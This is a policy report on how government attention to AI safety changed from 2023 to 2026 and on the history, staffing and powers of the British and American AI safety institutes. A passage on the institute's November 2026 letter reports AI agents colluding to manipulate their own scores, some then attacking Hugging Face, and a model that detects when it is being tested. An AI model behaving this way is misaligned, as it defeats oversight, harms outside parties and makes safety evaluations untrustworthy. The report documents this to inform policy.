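Kraus gives the Trump administration, which saw foreign technology rules as attacks on American companies, much of the responsibility. Partisanship was another reason, as some Republicans had come to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, partly because the term had sometimes covered misinformation and diversity. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". A leader who understands the term this way may reject all work labeled AI safety, including work on biological weapons.

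However, France had changed course before Trump's return. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, only 18 months after proposing to extend the Act to such models. The three governments argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete. The desire for growth was therefore enough to change a government's position without pressure from Washington.

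Still, rivalry does not rule out safety work. President Biden expanded controls on chip exports to China and also reached an agreement with President Xi Jinping to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. How much caution harms an industry is also debatable. Kraus notes that basic safeguards could prevent an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, which would destroy public trust. He also lists exceptions to the retreat, including 18 new AI laws in California and one in Texas, but considers them increasingly rare.

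### The companies' influence

AI companies influence governments through money, contacts and knowledge that officials lack. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed strict AI rules, started with more than $100 million for the midterm elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In Britain, lgonza's count of meetings showed that the science department heard far more about AI from industry than from anyone else.

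The amount spent on lobbying and the number of meetings held do not show whether lobbying changed anyone's mind. France's reversal comes closer to showing that it did. Mistral AI, a start-up in which the French government placed great hopes, raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs and was a founding member of President Macron's party. He warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Within months, France came out against binding rules. Kraus says only that lobbying has likely played a role, because Macron had supported technology companies since 2017 and may have needed little persuading.

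The companies' expertise may matter more than their budgets. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the G7's 2023 code of conduct was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House. Officials who want to regulate a technology they have never built naturally start with what its builders say is feasible. That can produce sensible rules, but it also lets the companies decide which questions come up first.

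Several leading AI companies have welcomed attention to AI safety, while the industry has mostly resisted binding duties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before Congress in May 2023, at a time when he was publicly warning of human extinction. Burnham had also heard warnings from inside the companies. This combination of openness and resistance would help explain why so much attention has ended in voluntary agreements.

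### The case for waiting

Leaders may also have good reasons to spend little time on AI safety, since experts disagree about how large the danger is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The others thought it less likely, and many of them much less.

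The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor an accepted theory to work from, so their numbers are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem of legitimacy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can reasonably accept, and a forecaster's hunch does not meet that standard.

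In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the discussion of existential risk premature until somebody had a design for a system that could match even a cat's ability to learn. On this view, engineers make a technology safe by working on actual machines, as they did with aircraft, and legislators who try to do it beforehand will regulate the wrong thing. Kraus gives the example of a law that could require one round of tests for each very large model before release. If future systems keep improving while people use them, the test results will no longer describe the system in use.

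Others accept that AI needs government attention but want it focused on harms that are already happening. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They objected that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted from exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that powerful technologies spread through an economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly, and that this leaves time to respond. In the meantime, governments can strengthen hospitals, courts and computer networks to withstand many kinds of failure. These measures help whether or not the worst predictions come true, so a prime minister facing a war, a housing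 shortage and angry voters can justify them more easily than some AI safety proposals.

Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on having time to react. Wiener argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from them by experience, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. Kraus points out that countries with different interests could take years to agree and that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify compliance. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general dilemma in 1980: while a technology is young, governments can steer it but do not know its effects, and by the time they know them, it has become too entrenched to change easily.

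LeCun's objection that there was nothing yet to examine no longer held after AI agents hacked real companies in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities is weakened less, because such hacking provides little evidence about the chance of extinction. Even a leader who fully accepts their argument has reason to fund testing, which gathers evidence without committing the government to any particular rule.

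### Comparing the explanations with the record

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of attention between 2023 and 2026. The predictions in this table are simplified, and a defender of any explanation could adjust its prediction.

| Explanation | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 | Expected in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has experienced the disaster | Low | Low | Higher, after serious incidents |
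| Voters do not reward prevention | Low | Low | Higher in America, with a worried public and an election near |
| The problem has no owner | Low | Higher, since institutes existed | Higher |
| Growth and rivalry with China | Fairly low | Low | Low, since the rivalry continued |
| Company influence | High, as executives gave warnings | Low, as companies stressed growth | High, as companies reported incidents |
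| Experts disagree | Low | Low | Low, unless experts converged |
| Actual attention | High | Low | High |

A condition that hardly changes can explain why attention is usually low, but not why it rises and falls. Expert disagreement is the clearest example. Experts also disagreed in 2023, when leaders attended the Bletchley summit. In 2025, leaders paid less attention even though evidence of danger was growing and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because of concerns about biological threats. Disagreement may have given leaders a respectable reason for a decision they had made on other grounds. The weakest explanation, at least in its simple form, is that no one was responsible for the problem. Attention fell after governments had created bodies to take responsibility for it.

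The main change by 2023 was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within four months, 58% of American adults had heard of it, according to a Pew poll. Politicians could now try for themselves a technology they had previously known only from reports. ChatGPT was not a disaster, but Wiener's theory can still explain its effect if a vivid demonstration can draw some of the attention that a catastrophe would. The theory better fits 2026, when attention returned after incidents involving rogue agents and a cyberattack on a British ministry.

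An alarming event does not by itself show a leader what to do. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects reach the top of a government's agenda, using 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He found three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, a crisis or a striking statistic makes people see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, often long before anyone in power wants them. In the political stream, elections, changes of government and the public mood make leaders more or less receptive.

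A subject rises on the government's agenda when the three come together, which Kingdon called a "policy window". They usually have to be joined by someone he called a policy entrepreneur, who keeps a proposal ready, waits for a suitable problem and presents the proposal as the solution. Windows close quickly because the crisis fades, the official in charge moves on, or the government does something small and feels it has dealt with the matter.

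In 2023 ChatGPT drew leaders' attention to AI safety. A government could set up a small expert unit to test models within months and without a new law, and Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on the subject. By early 2025 attention had shifted to DeepSeek's model, which people took as a warning about losing the AI race. Donald Trump had just returned to the White House, and Emmanuel Macron had come to see AI mainly as an opportunity for French industry. Specialists still had safety proposals, but the problem that concerned leaders and the politics now favoured a different policy. In 2026 the incidents drew attention back to the danger. Independent audits, testing standards and working institutes were ready for use, Trump faced midterm elections, and a new British prime minister needed an agenda for the country's G20 presidency.

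Kingdon's account fits all three periods, partly because it is so flexible. Someone who already knows that attention rose can nearly always find an event, a proposal and an opening to account for it. The account is more useful for explaining which policies result from that attention. A government in a hurry picks from the proposals already available, and in 2023 the one available was an institute without legal powers.

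The causes of the 2025 decline are hard to separate because of their timing. Trump took office on 20 January, DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and the Paris summit opened three weeks later. Growth and company influence are even harder to separate, because the companies' main argument was growth. In France, a minister who listened to Mistral would have reached the same position as one who cared only about French jobs. Most signatories of the 2026 Delhi declaration have no frontier developer to protect, yet they too preferred a text about AI's benefits. This is weak evidence that the hope of growth can lead governments to neglect safety even without a powerful domestic company, although American companies also lobby abroad.

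Britain and the United States offer a similar comparison for 2026. Trump and Burnham took up AI safety within about two months of each other, although Trump had an election five weeks away and British law did not require a general election until 2029. An approaching election was therefore probably not necessary, and the incidents were the more likely common cause. Both leaders still acted as though the race continued. Trump asked the companies for voluntary promises, and Burnham sought an international agreement before a dedicated law at home, as one would expect from leaders who had become worried about AI but were still afraid of being the only ones to slow down.

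## How was Britain's institute set up, and how strong is it?

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers put together in a few months, before any other country had a comparable body. Its founders set it up without legal powers or its own legal basis, which saved time. Three years later the institute was much larger and formally closer to the prime minister, but it still could not force companies to cooperate.

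### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products. The taskforce was meant to work on the safety of these models, but also to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own AI abilities. By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its researchers were preparing for the Bletchley summit. Hogarth (2024) recalled in *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's third progress report, that the summit opened with the researchers' demonstrations. He hoped these would prove that a government could build the skill to test AI for itself.

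On 2 November, the second day of the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, so the institute started with a chair, an advisory board and researchers already at work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the safety research and evaluations, and kept the work on public services and British capabilities for its own policy teams.

### How it got started so quickly

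Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines under a chair from outside government. For AI they chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who reported directly to Sunak and Donelan rather than through the usual chain of officials. Hogarth stayed on as chair of the institute, but its founding paper did not mention the direct line to the prime minister. That line depended on a leader who cared about the subject, as Sunak did, and he lost office in July 2024. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he later said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

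Hiring was the next obstacle, because civil servants normally get their posts through fair and open competition, which is slow. AI companies usually take about a week from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service appointments and can by law allow exceptions to open competition if the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 the institute's ministry asked for exceptions, arguing that the team's task was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the necessary skills.

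The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without open competition if the type of role and the method of selection stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on its use of the exceptions, and the Commission published those for more senior roles. As its confidence grew, the Commission allowed more appointments and later offered the arrangement to other organisations. This is the Commission's account of its own success, but other organisations' use of the method suggests that the institute had found a gap in the normal rules.

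The founders also saved time by placing the institute inside an existing ministry. A minister can create a unit there by administrative decision and pay for it from the ministry's budget, whereas a separate public body with its own powers usually needs an Act of Parliament. But this arrangement left the institute insecure, and within three years ministers had renamed and moved it.

### Mission, teams and staff in 2024

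The founding paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. This is a modest aim for a safety body, since a government can foresee a danger and still fail to prevent it. But it suited an organisation that could examine models and advise people, and had no power to give orders.

By February 2024 Hogarth had organised the testing into four areas:

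- Misuse, which meant how far a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon.
- Societal impacts, such as the effects on people who talk to AI systems.
- Autonomous systems, including whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models.
- Safeguards, and how well they withstood attempts to get round them.

Three research directors led the science: Geoffrey Irving, who had run a safety team at Google DeepMind; Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford; and Yarin Gal, an associate professor. When Hogarth and one of Donelan's advisers began hiring in July 2023, a possible recruit had doubted that they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Jade Leung came from OpenAI. David Krueger returned to academic work after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research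 director in October, did not take up the role as planned.

In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had 23 technical researchers, and he wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By his count, the team's combined experience with frontier AI rose from 150 to 168 years between November and January. More than 20 outside organisations helped build the tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the technical team had passed 30 by May, and the institute had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it examined.

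The institute evaluated 16 models in its first twelve months, according to *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that cooperated, and the institute also tested models that were already public. Its staff used automated sets of hundreds of questions for quick assessments and had specialists test models more closely. They also ran "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials. In these, people such as novices or computer science students attempt part of a harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure whether it makes them more successful.

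Testing was one of the institute's three lines of work. It also wanted other researchers to do far more on AI safety, so it published its testing software and paid for outside projects. Finally, it worked with governments and companies towards common standards, including thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards. Ilott and Leung rewrote the institute's mission as giving governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of advanced AI.

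Yann LeCun, who considered the discussion of existential risk premature, welcomed the institute in 2023 because he hoped it would bring hard data to a field he thought was full of wild speculation.

The institute's size at the end of 2024 is harder to establish. Ilott and Leung's review gave no headcount or budget, so it does not show whether the institute reached Hogarth's target. The founding paper's promise of steady annual funding did not include an amount either.

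### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) called this a "reset". The institute's remit no longer included bias and freedom of speech, although the founding paper had listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the first things to evaluate. Crime became more prominent, with a new team that would work with the Home Office on the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

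The announcement came three days after the Paris summit, where JD Vance had mocked worries about safety. The timing suggests that ministers wanted a name and remit that the US government would find easier to accept. They also had domestic reasons, since disputes about bias and free speech could have drawn a small technical body into party politics.

The change was smaller than the new name implied. Kyle, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Ten days after the renaming, ministers repeated the point in a statement and promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit, and its research agenda lists autonomous systems alongside cyberattacks,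 chemical and biological risks, and crime.

The AI Security Institute's researchers stopped studying bias but continued some work on society, including AI's effects on its users. In October 2026 the institute still listed a large study of how chatbots persuade people among its main achievements.

The institute also kept growing. By its own count, it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and according to its website, it had over 100 technical staff in October 2026. It had awarded more than £15 million in grants, according to a description of its work from earlier that year. Its leadership was less stable. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024, Adam Beaumont was interim director in early 2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by September. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a background that fit the institute's turn towards security.

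### The move to the centre

Before the move, the institute ranked fairly low in the official hierarchy. In early 2026 it advertised for a "seasoned Whitehall operator" to join a strategy unit inside the AI Director General's Group, a division of the ministry. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, part of the job was to make sure the institute had political backing for its most important work, which suggests that its position was not secure. But it also had an informal route to the top through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. As in Hogarth's time, one person's access made up for the several layers of officials above the institute.

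In July 2026, soon after taking office, Andy Burnham abolished the ministry and assigned the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government's page about the institute places it in the Cabinet Office, but the institute's website still listed the abolished ministry as its parent on 30 November. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, was attached to both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

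Reorganisation did not make the institute more responsive to Parliament. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and work. The institute took almost two months to confirm that it would, then proposed a date when members would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, rebuked de Zoete for this and demanded an answer within eight days. The reorganisation may explain some of the delay, but the chair had to rely on a letter because no statute sets out the institute's duties to Parliament.

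### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the use of AI to build AI. In 2023 the institute's founding paper had suggested tracking whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. Hogarth included this in his list of tests three months later, and by November 2026 the possibility had become the main warning.

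The full automation of AI research is known as recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They argue that as the companies' models improve, they do more of the work of building the next models, which then arrive sooner and can do even more. In their view, this leaves the people in charge with less time to examine each model and less understanding of how it was made. This reasoning is behind the warning about losing control that Burnham read out to MPs.

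ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter, gives several of their figures for the first step. For every day an OpenAI researcher worked, AI agents under that researcher's direction did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days, up from half a day at the beginning of the year. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development, up from less than 1% in February. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that this was making models improve about twice as fast as before.

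The institute's own measurements supported this. The length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete alone had once doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

Human supervision, by contrast, was weakening. According to ai-monitor's summary of the letter, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system flagged about 100,000 of their records as suspicious, and people looked at roughly 50 of those. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had cooperated for five days to manipulate their own scores. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI learned of it only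 when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Tests may not catch such behaviour in advance, since OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, suspected it was being tested in 85% of the institute's test runs.

De Zoete and Burnikell, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They had no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

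The figures leave little doubt that AI is doing a fast-growing share of AI research. It is less clear whether the process will escape its supervisors' control, and the directors described themselves as highly uncertain about this. On the day the letter came out, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explained that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

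The letter also shows how much the institute depends on the companies. Its staff can test a finished model themselves, but they need the companies' help to count the agents inside OpenAI or Anthropic or to learn how many warnings people there read. A company that stopped publishing those figures would not break any British law.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and gave it more to do. The institute had only two weeks left to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting on 14 and 15 December. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham had also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to the companies.

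Only part of the Budget's £500 million is for testing frontier AI, and the government has not said how much, so the funding for these tasks is unclear. The comparison with the American institute is a better guide to the British institute's resources, and puts its budget at roughly $80 million a year.

### Its strength in 2024 and in late 2026

| Measure | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the head of government | Medium. A ministry stood in between, though Sunak took a personal interest until July. | High. The institute belongs to the prime minister's own department, and its directors write to him. |
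| Legal power | None. | None. |
| Money and staff | High for a new body, with more than 30 technical researchers by May. | High, with more than 100 technical staff and about eight times the American budget. |
| Access to models | Medium. Several leading companies let it test their models, all voluntarily. | Medium. It sees models before release, which few governments do, but lost this access for 17 days in the autumn. |

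The rating for closeness is the one most likely to change. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham each treated the institute differently within three years, and another prime minister could lose interest in it without abolishing it. Staff numbers are less likely to change, because a hundred specialists with working tests and secure computers are hard to assemble, and a government that broke up the team could not quickly rebuild it.

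The original plan to give the institute legal power has failed. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung expected the government to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they considered critical to its "power and independence". Two years later no such law existed. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about binding regulatory functions, the government stressed the institute's commitment to scientific research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In May 2026 an MP called the reliance on voluntary commitments insufficient. Narayan had just described the government's approach as building expertise in the institute, developing a wider industry of AI testers and regulating AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. By August he was willing to consider compulsory testing before release if it proved necessary,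 according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

### Is it still the right design?

There are good reasons to think that the institute does well what its founders built it to do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call it "highly effective". They point to the dozens of vulnerabilities it found in models before release, the safety organisations around the world that use its software, and the specialists it attracted for less than companies would have paid. According to The Star, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026. It published its findings within six days of the announcement.

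In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October article for *The House*, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She reported that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but that it was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. An institute that needs the companies' goodwill has to be careful about siding with people who want to regulate them.

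Even Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that the institute should rely less on early access to models. In September, the White House had asked American companies to hold back new models from the British testers until US agencies finished their own reviews. The restriction ended after 17 days, but it showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's central task. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to do more research on verification (ways of checking what AI developers are really doing). They also warn against stretching its technical staff too thinly, a danger that Burnham's new assignments have increased.

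The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the institute an independent "arm's-length" body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. It would still not be a regulator, because enforcing rules could damage the trust that makes it useful as a technical adviser. In July 2026 the government instead brought the institute closer to the prime minister. The move gives its warnings a better chance of being heard, and the reception of the November letter is good evidence of this. But staff may also find it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses the prime minister.

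The most serious doubt about the institute's design comes from its own letter. The institute does much of its testing shortly before a model's release, on the assumption that the danger begins when the public can use it. According to ai-monitor's summary of the letter, companies use their most capable models internally for months to build the next generation before any government tester sees them. Some of those models may never be released. If companies do this, a law that only required testing before release would still allow much of the work that worries the institute's directors to happen before the institute tested the models.

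## How was the American institute set up, and how strong is it?

The American institute dates from the same week as the British one, but it started with less. Britain already had a working taskforce to build on, while the US Commerce Department had only a plan for a new unit inside NIST, and Congress did not fund the unit until March 2024. It has since had three names and a quick succession of leaders.

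### Biden's order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it can rely only on powers that the Constitution or existing laws already grant the president. Biden gave tasks to many agencies, and NIST's were mostly technical: to write guidelines for testing AI systems, study ways of recognising AI-generated content, and promote international standards. NIST asked outsiders for advice on this work, and one reply was *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024) from IAPS, a think tank that studies the risks of frontier AI.

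Biden's executive order did not mention a safety institute. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced one in London on 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set it up to do much of the work that the order had assigned to NIST. A later president could therefore revoke the order without abolishing the institute.

Biden also required companies training the very largest models to report to the Commerce Department and share the results of their own safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The department's export control bureau administered the requirement, so the institute could remain a voluntary partner of the companies.

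NIST was in some ways a natural home for the institute. It has supplied American industry with measurements and standards since 1901, has almost no regulatory role, and published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Companies were used to dealing with it. But its director reports to the commerce secretary, who also has to attend to trade, the census and the weather service.

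A body founded in this way is easy to change. A new president can cancel an executive order, and a commerce secretary can quickly rename a unit, rewrite its mission or replace its head. Congress controls the money, but no statute fixes the institute's duties. An Associated Press (AP) story published by ABC News compared the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets safety standards. Congress wrote the main parts of that work into law, so a transport secretary who wanted to keep crash results secret would have to get the law changed. The officials above the AI institute can simply tell its staff to stop publishing.

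### A dozen people in 2024

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly to lead the institute. Kelly was an economic adviser in Biden's White House and had helped write the executive order. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the risk framework, became chief technology officer. Paul Christiano joined in April as head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models.

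In March VentureBeat, a technology news site, cited at least two anonymous sources who said that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about human extinction, would damage the institute's objectivity. Others defended his qualifications, which were hard to dispute. He had led language model alignment at OpenAI and founded a research group that tested models for dangerous abilities. The dispute was partly about what kind of body the institute should be, since NIST's scientists were used to measuring things that everyone agreed existed, while Christiano worked on dangers that many experts still considered speculative.

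Kelly published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, during the Seoul summit. She argued that people would benefit from AI only if it was safe, and that safety needed a science that barely existed. The institute would therefore test advanced models, research better ways to test them, and turn the results into guidelines that companies and other governments could use. The plan was close to Britain's, but even late in the year Kelly had only about a dozen staff.

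To make up for this, the Commerce Department had founded an industry consortium in February with more than 200 members, including the leading AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Members signed research agreements with NIST and joined working groups on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The consortium gave a tiny institute access to expertise it could not afford to hire, but made it depend on the organisations whose products it was meant to examine. The consortium outlasted the Biden administration, and The National (2026) reported that NIST renamed it in May 2026, promised to continue "some of its previous work" and invited new members.

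The institute also wrote guidance the way NIST usually does, by publishing a draft, collecting comments and revising. The July 2024 draft guidelines on misuse of powerful models went through this process. SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 members in software and publishing, sent Kelly its comments on 9 September. The method is slow, but it lets companies point out what would not work, and they are more likely to follow voluntary guidance they helped shape.

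Biden raised the institute's standing on 24 October 2024 with a national security memorandum, a directive to the agencies that deal with defence and intelligence. He made the institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, before or after release, and gave it 180 days to test at least two frontier models. The tests had to check whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical or biological weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Biden assigned classified tests to agencies with the necessary clearances, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking and the Energy Department for nuclear weapons.

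In November the institute began chairing a taskforce that brought these agencies together. Its August agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had already given it models to test. But the memorandum provided no money or staff, and Donald Trump won the presidential election less than two weeks after its release.

### Mould and blackouts at NIST

NIST could not easily help the institute from its own resources. In March 2024 Congress cut the agency's budget by more than 10%, to $1.46 billion, in the same law that allowed up to $10 million for the institute. Any money NIST moved to AI would have come from laboratories that had just lost funding.

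NIST's buildings were in poor condition too. In 2023 a National Academies committee described years of neglected maintenance, and more than 60% of NIST's facilities fell short of federal standards for acceptable condition. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that black mould had driven some employees out of their offices and that researchers slept in their laboratories to protect their work during power cuts. Some staff carried hard drives between buildings because the internet connection could not handle large files.

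The poor state of NIST's buildings mattered less for the institute than for NIST's physicists, since people who test language models mostly need computers and can rent computing power, but it still made hiring harder. Kelly was competing for specialists with companies that paid several times a civil servant's salary, and she could not offer good working conditions to make up the difference. Congress had given NIST one task after another and for many years did not pay to keep the roof from leaking, so the institute's small budget was not a sign of particular hostility to AI safety.

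### The bills that failed

Members of both parties tried to give the institute a legal basis in 2024. In April Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate with two colleagues. It would have written the institute and its work on voluntary standards and testing into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July. On 11 September the House Science Committee approved a similar bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte, who called the body a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Nine months later the Trump administration also dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name.

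In October more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to pass a law before the end of the year. Neither bill got a vote in the full House or Senate, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Time was short after the election, and Republican senators had little reason to secure Biden's institute a few weeks before Trump could decide what to do with it.

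A law establishing the institute would have made its basic duties harder to change, and only Congress could have abolished it. The law probably would not have guaranteed more money, because Congress sets budgets separately, and the Commerce Department would still have chosen the director. Officials could still have stopped publication in 2026 unless the law had also required the institute to publish its results.

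The idea came back under Trump. In a draft of 22 June 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) listed duties for the institute and allowed, but did not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own. The study would also recommend any additional authority the institute should have.

### From safety to standards

The Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order", which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting duty for the largest models. The institute remained, but for more than four months nobody outside the administration knew whether it would last.

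Kelly left in early February. The administration took no one from the institute to the Paris summit that month. Reports followed that NIST would dismiss as many as 500 recent hires, who were on probation and so much easier to dismiss than other federal employees. Nearly everyone at the institute was a recent hire because it was barely a year old. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to consortium members and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

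On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept "safety" in the institute's new name and left its responsibilities largely the same. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June, the name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title.

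Lutnick complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's guidelines had always been voluntary. His complaint fits Biden's order as a whole better than the institute, and he may have aimed it mainly at Republicans who wondered why the administration was keeping the institute.

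The new mission kept much of the old one. Lutnick made the institute "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing, nearly the same role Biden had given it in his memorandum eight months earlier. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for national security risks and help write voluntary standards. NIST told its staff and advisers in a presentation that the institute would stay inside the agency (NIST, 2025). The same presentation shows that NIST's own leadership was thin at the time, with acting heads for its finances, legal office, buildings and standards coordination.

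The changes are clearest in the list of duties, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives today, with "SI" in place of "AI". Three of them would have looked out of place in Kelly's strategic vision:

- The institute assesses AI systems from rival countries, including how widely people use them and whether they contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in.
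- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.
- It works with NIST to secure American "dominance" of international standards.

The list also includes an instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. The examples leave out models that act maliciously on their own and models that build other models, both of which Biden had named. They are not exhaustive, so staff could still study these dangers, and the incidents of 2026 made them easier to demonstrate. But early testing is meant partly to find risks before they are demonstrable, and a body that waits until then cannot do that.

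### Why the institute outlived the order

The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order partly for legal reasons. Its staff worked in an agency that Congress had founded, on money that Congress had approved, so revoking the order's instructions did not dismiss them. Lutnick would have had to decide separately to close the institute, and he had reasons not to.

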